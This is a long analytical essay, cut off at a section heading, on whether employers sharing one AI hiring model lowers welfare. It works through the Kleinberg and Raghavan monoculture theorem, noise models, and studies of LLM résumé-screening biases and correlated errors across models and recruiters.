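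If θ gives Ana, Ben and Cora weights of 4, 2 and 1, each comes first under Plackett-Luce exactly as often as under the Mallows model with accuracy 2. When the rival has hired Ben, Plackett-Luce puts Ana ahead of Cora 80% of the time, on both the rival's ranking and a fresh one. Under Mallows, Ana is ahead of Cora on 76% of fresh rankings but on only 67% of rankings that put Ben first. This gap accounts for the whole value of independence in the Mallows example, because shared and fresh rankings do equally well when the rival has hired Ana or Cora.

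To learn whether sharing a model will hurt them, deployers therefore need to know both how often it puts the best candidate first and how good its second choice is when its first choice is wrong. Most benchmarks of hiring tools measure how often the best candidate comes first.

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) applies both descriptions to the rankings of a person and an algorithm working together. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) reports that a Mallows model fit the data better than Plackett-Luce in one comparison, and cites an earlier study of potato rankings with the same result. These two results are weak evidence about rankings of job applicants.

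### What happens when independence has no value

Even with three candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan constructed noise that makes independence a disadvantage. Their candidates are worth 1.75, 0.5 and 0. Each candidate's score has a 5% chance of being one point too high and a 5% chance of being one point too low, and is otherwise exact. The best candidate loses first place only if their score is a point too low and another candidate's is a point too high.

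The best candidate is nearly always at the top of the shared ranking. When it is, this rules out some cases in which the worst candidate gained a point by chance and overtook the middle one. The rest of the ranking is then slightly more reliable than a fresh ranking, and the firm that hires second gains about 0.0008 by sharing. The noise in this example is discrete, which the theorem doesn't allow, but Kleinberg and Raghavan note that a smooth approximation gives the same result.

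If independence has no value at the firms' existing level of accuracy, the paradox does not occur in any random utility model. A shared algorithm only as accurate as the private evaluators would give at least as much welfare as two private rankings. Two firms that share a ranking hire its top two candidates. Shrinking the noise can correct a wrong order but never create one, so those candidates get better on average as the algorithm improves, and a more accurate algorithm would give more welfare. Under Plackett-Luce, a firm should therefore use the most accurate ranking it can get, whatever its rival does.

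### When a better rival is easier to compete with

Kleinberg and Raghavan found an exception to the preference for weaker competition, using three candidates worth 3, 2 and 0. The algorithm's scores are nearly always off by about 0.91 points, up or down with equal chance, and very rarely by about 9.1 points. The private evaluators' errors follow the same pattern but are larger, at about 1.11 and 11.1 points.

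The difference in size affects only one comparison. When the middle candidate has a small unlucky error and the worst has a small lucky one, a private evaluator scores them 0.89 and 1.11 and gets their order wrong, while the algorithm scores them 1.09 and 0.91 and gets it right. Every other comparison has the same result with either source, so the algorithm puts the best candidate first exactly as often as a private evaluator does.

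The correction changes the top choice only when a ten-point error has moved the best candidate to last place. The algorithm then sometimes ranks the middle candidate first, where a private evaluator would have ranked the worst candidate first.

A private firm that hires after this rival is better off if the rival has hired the middle candidate rather than the worst one, because the middle candidate is the person the firm was likely to confuse with the best. If the middle candidate is gone, the firm chooses between people worth 3 and 0. It almost always chooses correctly, so its expected hire is worth about 3. If the worst candidate is gone, it chooses between people worth 3 and 2. It chooses wrongly about a quarter of the time, so its expected hire is worth about 2.75. The rival also gains by hiring the middle candidate, who is worth 2 instead of 0.

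The benefit to the private firm is tiny, about 0.0003 if one score in a hundred has a ten-point error. But the example shows that a more accurate rival isn't necessarily a tougher competitor. That depends on which candidates the rival takes more often and how well the next firm can tell the remaining ones apart.

The harm in Theorem 1 can't occur at accuracies where this preference fails. A firm whose rival has adopted the algorithm will adopt it too only if

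U_A + U_AA ≥ U_H + U_AH

If a private firm does at least as well against an adopter as against another private firm, then U_AH is at least U_HH. The right-hand side is then at least W_HH, the firms' combined welfare when both stay private. So whenever both firms willingly adopt, their combined welfare is at least W_HH.

### Errors that repeat

A large language model's errors differ from the noise in these examples because most of them recur when the model evaluates the same applicants again. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) ran each of several AI models three times on the same résumés. Most of the models had good or excellent rank agreement between runs, and two had an average correlation of at least 0.9. A few gave much less stable scores. Asking the same model again is therefore a poor way to get the committee's independent second ranking.

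An error can be perfectly repeatable and still look random to an employer. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) shows how this might happen. Chen and Xiao created candidate profiles at set levels of competence and wrote up each profile in several ways, varying the wording, structure, polish and quality of text extraction. They discarded any version that changed the underlying evidence. Across six set-ups with open models, they found that being good at identifying the stronger candidates did not make a model's decisions stable when the presentation changed.

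An employer can't tell in advance which applicants have used wording that its model underrates. If applicants' wording choices are independent of each other and unrelated to ability, they have the same effect as noise in a random utility model. The theorem's averages are then over many pools of applicants instead of many rankings of one pool. The theorem can therefore still apply when a model's errors are repeatable, although those errors matter a great deal to an applicant whom the same model ranks at every employer.

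### Errors that fall on many applicants at once

A single error that affects a whole group of applicants is a bigger problem for the noise models. Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text it wrote, is a good example now that applicants use AI to write their résumés.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, measured self-preference with 2,245 résumés written by people before language models were widely used. Each of several models wrote a new version of the opening summary from the rest of the résumé. The same model then saw the candidate's human and AI summaries in random order and picked the stronger. After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, they found self-preference of 67% to 82% in the larger models.

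These percentages are gaps between two selection rates, so GPT-4o's 82% means it picked its own summary in about 91% of pairs and the human one in about 9%. Quality alone doesn't explain the preference, because each of the three models that the researchers checked against human judges still consistently chose its own summary when the judges preferred the human one.

Self-preference was much weaker when a model compared its own summaries with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points after the adjustment, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own. Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with ten résumés competing for four interviews. Applicants who had used the screening model to write their summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified ones who had written their own. All the models date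 from 2023 or 2024, so newer models may show larger or smaller effects.

Random utility models of the kind Kleinberg and Raghavan use add separate noise to each candidate's value. But when a screening model favors its own text, an applicant ranked first because of an AI-written summary may well be followed by another such applicant. Suppose four applicants are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, and only the weaker two used the screening model to write their summaries. If the model ranks its own text first but is otherwise accurate, two firms that share it hire the applicants worth 1 and 0. If one firm used an accurate recruiter instead, the two firms would hire the applicants worth 1 and 3.

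The example is deliberately unfavourable, since sharing would do no harm if the two stronger applicants had used the model. But it suggests that group errors make an independent ranking more valuable than separate noise would, as long as the private evaluator doesn't have the same bias. If recruiters also favour polished AI prose, a firm gains much less by switching to them.

Group errors can also depend on how the employer asks the model to assess applicants. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions and swapped male and female first names between the CVs. The models chose the candidate with the female name in 56.9% of cases. When they rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, the difference between men's and women's ratings was negligible. An employer that compares applicants side by side may therefore get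 a different pattern of error from one that uses the same model to score them individually.

### The effect of the order in which applicants appear

When a model compares applicants side by side, the order in which the prompt lists them is another source of error. In the roughly 30,700 decisions that Rozado collected, models picked the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models had a significant preference for the first. The CVs in each pair were closely matched, but the same rate would result if the models ignored the CVs and picked the first candidate in 27% of pairs, then split the rest evenly between first and second.

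*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a later audit, found the opposite effect. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second. For two of them, the stronger résumé won less than half the time when it came first. The audit also gave the models four candidates in all 24 orders and found that the same qualifications could lead to different rankings. Employers therefore can't correct for order with a simple rule such as discounting the first name.

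The bias may grow with the number of options. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested models with up to 160 options in tasks that did not involve hiring. Most models, especially smaller ones, heavily favored options near the front of the list. Reversing the numbers attached to the options did not remove the effect, so position seems to be the main cause.

If a vendor shuffles the applicants once and sends every firm the resulting ranking, the effect of position is another source of random error that all the firms share. Only one applicant can be first, and the advantage this gives them puts all the others at a disadvantage. None of the noise models that Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed has this property.

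Deployers also can't count on Plackett-Luce to make sharing harmless. It assumes that the odds between two candidates stay the same whoever else is on the list. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this assumption. For one ordering of candidates for a nursing job, GPT-4's probability of choosing a particular candidate went from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between the control and test conditions. Those models are old, but any system that reads all the candidates together could have the same problem. Scoring each résumé separately avoids it.

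### One measure of accuracy for people and machines

In the theorem, the algorithm's errors and the recruiters' errors come from the same family of distributions, in which a single number, θ, sets the accuracy. But a language model and a recruiter probably make different kinds of mistakes. For example, the model may overrate text it wrote, while the recruiter may get tired after fifty résumés.

Improving a model doesn't necessarily reduce all its errors together. When Xu and colleagues told models to ignore who had written a summary, LLaMA 3.3-70B's preference for its own text fell from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's fell only from 82% to 61%. An instruction like this changes the mix of errors, and θ can't represent that change.

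A biased model might also violate a more basic assumption, that a ranking is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. Every noise model described so far satisfies this assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues build their main result on a stricter form of it and treat biased sources separately, with language models among their examples. The résumés in *Can AI Judge You?* that lost more often than not because they came first show how a model can violate the assumption for a given order of presentation.

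The theorem's conclusion can still be true when people and machines make different errors, because the payoffs don't depend on where the errors come from. Universal adoption is attractive and harmful whenever

U_H + U_AH < U_A + U_AA < U_H + U_HH

and adopting is also the better choice against a private rival. The first inequality means that a firm gains by adopting if its rival has adopted, and the second that both firms would have done better without the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan's two conditions guarantee that some accuracy satisfies both inequalities. Without a common family of errors there is no such guarantee, and one has to work out the payoffs for the particular model and the particular recruiters.

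### A model used as a filter

Many employers might use a model only to remove unsuitable applicants before recruiters look at the rest. This seems similar to the counterexample with values 3, 2 and 0, in which the better algorithm avoids the worst candidate more often but doesn't find the best one any more often.

By contrast, an ordinary filter that rules out the worst candidate usually gives the best one a better chance too. For example, the private evaluator puts Ana, Ben and Cora first with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If a filter removes Cora and splits her share of first places equally between the other two, Ana comes first 64% of the time instead of 57%, and a private firm that hires second expects a hire worth 0.97 instead of 1.05. The filter has made the rival a tougher competitor, as the preference for weaker competition requires.

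To match the counterexample, the rival must already have excluded the best candidate for some unrelated reason, such as a document that the software can't read properly. The filter would then help the rival choose the middle candidate over the worst, and leave the best for the next firm. That firm must also be very good at telling the best from the worst and rather bad at telling the best from the middle. If the candidates are worth 3, 2 and 0, and the firm ranks the middle candidate above the best a quarter of the time, it has to order the best and worst correctly in more than about 92% of cases. All this could happen, but it is hard to believe that it is common enough to outweigh the ordinary effect of a filter.

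Filtering doesn't remove the harm from sharing, either. When two firms fill one post each from three candidates, discarding the algorithm's last choice determines who is hired, however independently the firms' recruiters judge the other two. Total welfare is then the same as if the firms had shared the whole ranking. The recruiters' judgements matter much more if the shared filter passes 20 of 200 applicants for the two posts. The firms' independence therefore depends largely on how strict the filter is.

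In practice, the boundary between filtering and ranking is often unclear. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tests models that score each CV from 0 to 100, and uses that score both to label the CV as a fit or not and to rank it. In *Can AI Judge You?*, the cutoff for a shortlist recommendation ranged from 53 to 73 across models, so employers who apply the same threshold to different models would filter CVs with very different strictness.

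Some models have hardly filtered candidates. *You Are Rejected!* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate whose answers they graded, and that seven other models recommended every candidate with reservations. An employer using such a model would have to select candidates by the model's finer scores, if there were any, or leave the selection to its recruiters.

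### Testing the conditions on real rankings

No published study seems to have tested the two conditions on a language model's rankings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) probably comes closest. It used models to score real résumés against real job descriptions, then fed the scores into a simulated hiring market. Such simulations show who gets hired when firms use particular models, but they do not by themselves separate the value of an independent ranking from the effect of facing a stronger rival.

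Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that simulation can check both conditions for any noise and any mix of candidates that a computer can sample. To check them for a real model, a researcher would start with applicants whose later job performance an employer had recorded. The model and several recruiters would each rank the applicants separately. The researcher would then draw many small pools at random and simulate two firms hiring from each pool, under every combination of model and recruiter. The average value of the hires under each combination would give all the payoffs in the inequalities above.

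The preference for the first position has to be adapted for a model that repeats its errors, because the condition compares two independent rankings of the same kind and such a model supplies only one. The comparison is straightforward for recruiters. For the model, the researcher could skip the condition and compare what the second firm gets from the model with what it gets from a recruiter. If the model reads whole lists, the researcher should also have it rank each pool anew, with the applicants listed in random order, because how it orders two applicants may depend on who else is in the pool.

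A shortcut is to estimate the model's accuracy and simulate the rest. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a formula for judges with Gaussian errors. If ρ is the correlation between a judge's scores and the true values, the judge orders a random pair correctly with probability

p = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A model that picks the better of two applicants 75% of the time would have a correlation of about 0.71, which means its noise has the same variance as the applicants' true values. The paper warns that real judges may not fit the formula, for instance because their choices between pairs may not form a consistent ranking. A more serious problem here is that Gaussian noise always satisfies the preference for the first position, so a simulation built on this formula would confirm the condition regardless of the model's real errors.

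Finding the applicants' true values is harder than running the simulation, because employers see only the performance of the people they hired, who are not typical of all applicants. To get around this, *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) constructed résumés with known differences in qualifications. Many models did not consistently choose the better-qualified candidate or reliably decline to choose between equally qualified ones. A researcher could use such résumés to test whether a model's second choice is worse than a recruiter's first. To measure welfare, the researcher would still have to decide how much more each candidate is worth than the next, and should try several sets of values.

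The effect may also be too small to detect with any realistic set of applicants. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cora, sharing the algorithm lowers the combined value of the two firms' hires by about 0.005 per pool, and that value has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Distinguishing the loss from chance would take well over 100,000 independent pools. Drawing 100,000 pools from the same few hundred résumés would not be enough, because the model would make the same mistakes about the same people each time.

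## Whether the alternatives to a shared model make independent errors

An employer that turns down the shared model can rely on its own recruiters or buy a different AI model. Neither is likely to make errors as independent as the theorem assumes. The example with Ana, Ben and Cora shows how much less independent those errors can be before the harm from sharing a model disappears.

### How much correlation the harm survives

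Suppose the two firms' private rankings coincide with probability ρ and are independent the rest of the time. Both rankings have accuracy 2, and the shared model has accuracy 2.2. For now, the shared model's errors are independent of the private rankings' errors.

Coincidence makes a difference only to the firm that hires second. When the two rankings are the same, it gets that ranking's second choice, worth 1 on average, instead of the 1.0544 it expects with an independent ranking. Without the shared model, the two firms' combined welfare is therefore

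W_HH = 2.4830 − 0.0544ρ

If both firms adopt the model, their welfare is 2.4776 whatever ρ is. Their welfare with private rankings falls to the same level when ρ is about 0.10 (0.0054/0.0544). So if the private rankings coincide more than about a tenth of the time, adopting this model makes the firms better off. The threshold is low because adoption lowers welfare by only 0.0054 when ρ is 0.

A slightly less accurate model does more harm, and the harm persists at higher correlations between the recruiters' errors. Both firms adopt the model once its accuracy passes 2.137. This threshold doesn't depend on ρ, because a firm whose rival has adopted competes against the model's ranking, not the rival's recruiters. At the threshold, welfare is 2.4629 when both firms adopt, and W_HH falls to the same figure when ρ is about 0.37. When ρ is above 0.37, the shared model doesn't cause this harm at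 any accuracy. The firms also can't hurt themselves by failing to coordinate at lower accuracies, because a firm using its own recruiters then does at least as well against an adopter as against another firm using its own recruiters.

These thresholds change if the private rankings also match the shared model's. Suppose they match it as often as they match each other, or as close to that as the small difference in accuracy allows. A firm whose rival has adopted the model then gains less from its private ranking, because that ranking often repeats the model's. The firm therefore gives up its private ranking when the model is less accurate than before, and the harmful range moves down but does not disappear.

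| Probability that two rankings coincide | Harmful accuracies if only the private rankings coincide | Harmful accuracies if the shared model's ranking coincides with them too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.14 to 2.22 | 2.14 to 2.22 |
| 0.10 | 2.14 to 2.20 | 2.12 to 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 2.14 to 2.16 | 2.10 to 2.16 |
| 0.50 | none | 2.07 to 2.11 |
| 0.75 | none | 2.04 to 2.05 |

In the last column, some level of accuracy lowers welfare at every probability below 1. The largest possible loss shrinks as the probability rises, from about 0.8% of welfare when the rankings are independent to 0.4% when they coincide half the time.

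In this set-up, ρ is also the correlation between two evaluators' errors on any yes-or-no question, such as whether each failed to put the best candidate first. Several studies report this correlation for AI models, so we can compare their results with the thresholds. The comparison is rough because real rankings can be similar without being identical, and most of the studies use quiz questions instead of applicants.

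### How far recruiters agree

People who screen résumés disagree a lot. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), three annotators judged whether 61 candidates matched the jobs they were paired with. All three agreed on 41% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.167, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Recruiters' Inferences of Applicant Personality Based on Resume Screening* (Cole, Feild and colleagues, 2008) found low agreement among 244 recruiters who inferred personality traits from entry-level résumés. Kickresume, a company that sells résumé software, reports a higher average kappa of 0.49 between recruiters. Kappa depends heavily on how many clear-cut cases a sample contains, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

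Recruiters like these annotators may be independent largely because they are unreliable. Two people who often reach opposite verdicts can't be making all the same mistakes, but frequent disagreement also means frequent errors. Whenever three annotators split on a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong. These three split on 59% of the pairs, so if each pair had a right answer, their average error rate was at least about 20%.

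The theorem requires independence between firms, but most studies of recruiters compare people who follow the same instructions. *Finding the right candidate* describes reviewers who rated 300 résumés for clinical research jobs. They agreed little on the first batch, then agreed more once they had settled which degrees and experience should count. An employer that writes such guidelines makes its own decisions more consistent without becoming less independent of its rivals. But if a whole profession adopts the same guidelines, recruiters at different firms may start to make the same mistakes even without shared software.

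Firms can also share recruiters. Cowgill and Perkowski (2024), in *Delegation in Hiring*, note that firms increasingly delegate screening to outside recruiters. If two employers hire the same agency, the same person may screen applicants for both, so the employers' errors may not be independent.

### Prejudices that employers share

Prejudice is the most familiar source of correlated human error. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. They found that employers were on average 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones, with large differences between employers (cited in Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026, *Monocultural Biases*). A bias like this correlates some employers' errors without making them all reject the same people.

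Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the experiment to see how often the same fictitious applicant got no callback from any employer. The rates closely matched what independent decisions would produce. This gives the theorem's assumption only limited support, because the economists had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, which left few real differences in ability for employers to misjudge together. The economists also rarely sent an identical résumé to several employers, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat résumés with the same name and a few other matching traits as one applicant. The result does suggest that shared prejudice was too weak to have much effect on which applicants were rejected by every employer.

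### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, is the largest comparison of AI models' errors. It uses answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other, Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

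Random picking is a low standard for comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even two students who had never met would fall for the same ones. How agreement varies between pairs of models is more informative. On HELM, having the same maker raised agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in both models' accuracy raised it by more than 13. On the larger leaderboard, a shared maker or a shared architecture mattered more than accuracy. But on both, more accurate models made more similar errors even when their makers differed. An employer that wants a good alternative to the leading model will probably choose another leading model, whose errors are likely to be among the most similar to those of the first.

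Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 1,800 pairings of résumés with job descriptions. They rated 450 of them by hand and treated the gap between a model's score and the human rating as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Coming from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation.

That figure would put rival models far above both thresholds, but it is probably too high. If the human rating of an applicant is two points too low, two models that rate the applicant correctly will both seem to overrate that applicant by two points. People agree so little about résumés that this could account for much of the correlation.

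In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three AI judges reached different verdicts on 39% of résumés, which suggests some independence. This figure may overstate how independent the models are, because the theorem depends on rankings, and two models can rank applicants identically but give different verdicts if one is stricter.

### Simulated hiring with several models

Kim and colleagues used their models' scores in two simulations of hiring. In the first, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants on its model's ranking. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview. When the firms used a variety of models, around 20% had none. Some of these applicants may have been rejected correctly, because a weak applicant should miss the top quarter at every firm.

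The second simulation is closer to the theorem. Fifteen firms each hired one of 30 applicants whom the researchers had rated by hand. The best applicants were least likely to find a job when every firm used the same model. They did better when each firm picked a model at random. Picking at random did not change the models' accuracy on average, so the difference came from sharing a model.

Results were best when the firms used recent models from five companies, although these models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. As the theorem allows, the firms gained more from the newer models' accuracy than they lost from the extra correlation.

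### Measurements on newer models

Chen, Kohli, and Gorbett et al. measured error correlations directly in 2026, so their results are easier to compare with ρ. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine makers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of mathematics and general questions, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same maker and 0.46 between models from different makers. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

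Avoiding the leading model seems to make errors more independent, but also avoiding its maker's other models seems to add little. When Chen put the same question to one model repeatedly, the errors in its answers had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for errors from different models of similar accuracy.

Chen also ran 67 models, including GPT-5.5, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Pairwise correlations are enough to analyze a market with two firms, but they may understate how often a large group of firms makes the same mistake.

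Whether models fail together also depends on the form of the task. When Chen gave models multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, the models never all got the same question wrong. Without the options, they all failed the same 10 of 79 questions. Choosing from a list of applicants is perhaps more like the multiple-choice version.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found correlations of a similar size on a different task. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39. The three pairs of models with the highest correlations each combined models from different makers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46.

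The correlation was not simply due to some items being harder than others. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average fell to 0.06. Kohli also calculated how many independent votes would carry as much information as the whole panel. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the answer is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

For people, the corresponding figure was between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the set of sentences. Kohli estimated it from samples of ten answers per item. If the formula applies to panels of ten, the correlation between two people's errors was only about 0.08 to 0.16, which is around the lower threshold for ρ and well below the upper one. But this comparison favours people, because their majority answer was treated as correct. If most of them made the same mistake, any model that avoided it would be marked wrong.

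Even a real fall in correlation may not prevent many shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim. If each model accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, it is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. In tests on 15 open models, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These test results come from a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. With a second type of classifier, pairs from different families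 shared slightly more errors than pairs from the same family.

Individual pairs varied much more, sharing errors on 0.5% to 29% of false claims. An employer would therefore learn more from testing a particular pair of models than from checking who made them.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. So a second model can often correct the first, if somebody can tell which is right.

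### Why models from different companies are alike

Much of the similarity seems to arise late in development. A developer first trains a base model to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions and give useful answers, a stage called post-training. Bone and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models from different companies. They gave each model a vacancy and two applicant profiles and asked it which applicant to call back. The vacancies covered 76 occupations.

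Post-training raised the average correlation between two models' choices by 0.38. The experiment had no record of which applicant was better, so this increase does not measure shared error. The post-trained models' choices also depended more on applicants' skills and job titles, and the increase in agreement was probably due in part to better choices.

Age bias is harder to explain that way. The post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than the base models to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted in that direction. The correlation between the models' demographic biases also rose by 0.09. Employers nearly always use post-trained models, so changing supplier may not remove such a bias.

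### Forecasting errors and their effect on people

People who consult AI models may lose some of their own independence. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this effect on the forecasting website Metaculus. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated probabilities for 568 questions whose outcomes were known. The models' errors, measured as the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites earlier research in which the correlation for human forecasters was 0.1 to 0.3.

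Some of this correlation comes from unpredictable outcomes rather than shared mistakes. Two forecasters who know nothing and always say 50% have identical errors, because only the outcome varies. An event that nobody could have foreseen increases the correlation in the same way. This part of the correlation doesn't matter for the theorem, because an independent evaluator would not have foreseen the event either. The same is true of facts about applicants that no evaluator can see.

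But the models made avoidable mistakes. Their average squared errors were between 0.161 and 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the Metaculus community. All three also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and this shared bias makes their errors less independent.

To test whether the models had influenced people, Spiro used 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last community forecast before that month with the first one after January 2023. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but they had also moved towards the truth. After adjusting for the movement towards the truth, Spiro found no significant effect of the models.

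This is weak evidence that people stayed independent. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, the test would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The second forecast usually came only a few months after the launch, when forecasters had little experience with ChatGPT and the three models in the study did not yet exist. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, so they may be less willing than most people to defer to a model.

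Spiro also found signs that people had influenced the models. Before ChatGPT, the community's biases on five topics already correlated with the models' at 0.87. On technology questions, for instance, both overestimated the chance of a yes by about 25 percentage points. The models may have learned human biases from their training data, but five topics are too few to establish this, and the resemblance was absent in the later questions. If recruiters and models do share biases, recruiters are not independent of the shared model, and the last column of the table also applies to them.

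### How much independence a rival model provides

A rival model's value to an employer depends on its accuracy and its correlation with the shared model. In the example, two firms with rankings of accuracy 2.2 each expect a hire worth 1.2388 if they share one ranking and 1.2669 if their rankings are independent. If they used two models whose errors had a correlation of 0.42, as Chen found between models of similar accuracy, each would expect 1.2551, more than half of the gain from independent rankings. With Spiro's figure of 0.77, each would expect 1.2453, less than a quarter of that gain. Switching to a rival model may therefore add little independence, especially if both models are among the most accurate.

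A small difference in accuracy could lead competing employers to use the same model even when good alternatives exist. In the original example, a firm whose rival has adopted the shared model gives up its own independent source once the shared model ranks the best candidate first about 2 percentage points more often than that source does. If the firm's source is another model whose ranking matches the shared model's half the time, a lead of about 1 point is enough.

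Recruiters probably make more independent errors than a rival model does. They often disagree with each other, and they seem to disagree with models too. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites a comparison in which GPT-4's ratings of 736 real applicants correlated only weakly with recruiters' ratings. But a sufficiently accurate shared model is still better for both firms, even if the recruiters are fully independent.

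The case for recruiters' independence also assumes that they form their own opinions. A recruiter who sees a model's score before reading the résumé may well repeat the model's mistakes, and two firms whose recruiters see the same model's scores first could end up sharing a ranking that neither formally adopted.

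## Whether deployers of one model receive the same ranking

In the theorem, every firm that adopts the algorithm receives the same ranking. Some hiring software works this way. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models from the vendor pymetrics that each screened applicants for several companies. An applicant who failed one of these models at one company would also fail it at the others.

Two employers using the same general AI model will often get different rankings. Each writes its own instructions, sets its own criteria and supplies its own information about the applicants, and some train the model further on their own records. The model also picks its words partly at random, so even identical requests can produce different scores. But these differences help employers only if the rankings are wrong about different people. If the model underrates everyone who has taken a career break, two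 employers can get very different lists and still miss the same good applicants.

### Early experiments with shared data and shared models

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues hypothesized that when decision-makers build their systems from the same parts, such as training data or a base model, the systems will tend to fail the same people. They called this the component-sharing hypothesis and tested it by comparing the share of people whom every system failed with the share expected if the systems failed independently.

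To test the effect of shared data, researchers trained simple models on credit and census records. They trained all the models on the same records in one set-up, and each model on a separate sample from the same source in the other. Error rates were nearly identical, but the models trained on the same records generally failed more of the same people. There were exceptions, and this difference disappeared as the samples grew, presumably because large samples from one source produce similar models.

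The results for shared base models were less consistent. One experiment used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Contrary to the hypothesis, models trained from scratch on the photographs failed the same people more often than models built on CLIP did. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of one small collection of photographs.

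The overlap in failures also depended on how the developers adapted the base model. It was greatest when they left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, and smaller when they retrained the whole model. With the language model RoBERTa, a method that changes less than 0.1% of the parameters reduced the overlap about as much as full retraining. How much of a model a deployer changes is therefore a poor guide to how much its mistakes will differ from those of other deployers.

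These experiments probably understate the overlap between competing employers, because the models that shared a base had different tasks, such as finding earrings and finding necklaces. Rival employers ask much the same question about the same applicants.

### When another run can correct a mistake

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyze mathematically when separate training runs on one dataset will make different mistakes. They distinguish errors due to the data from errors due to random choices during training. Nearly every run will misjudge a person about whom the data are misleading, but when the error depends on the random choices, another run will often judge the person correctly.

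Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose members are qualified for an unusual reason. A training set of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from this group. In that case, the data contain no evidence that such people are qualified, and every model trained on the data may reject the same good applicants. Training more models on the same data doesn't help. A training set of about 4,600 people would reduce the chance of missing the group to 1%.

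Errors from random choices are easier to deal with. Let q be the chance that a single run misjudges a given person. Let ρ be the chance that the prediction for that person changes when the developer draws a new dataset but keeps the random choices the same. If q is below one half, then for most datasets the chance that k separate runs all misjudge the person is at most

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 10% and ρ = 1%, this bound is 0.3ᵏ, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. If five firms each trained their own model, they would then all misjudge the person at most 0.24% of the time, compared with 10% if they all used the model from one training run.

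Deployers of a commercial AI model aren't in this position, because the maker has trained the model once for all of them. Every customer therefore gets a model with the same gaps in what it learned. Asking it again redoes only the random choice of words, which comes after most of the mistakes have been made. Cohen and colleagues leave systems that share a pretrained component for future work.

### Different prompts

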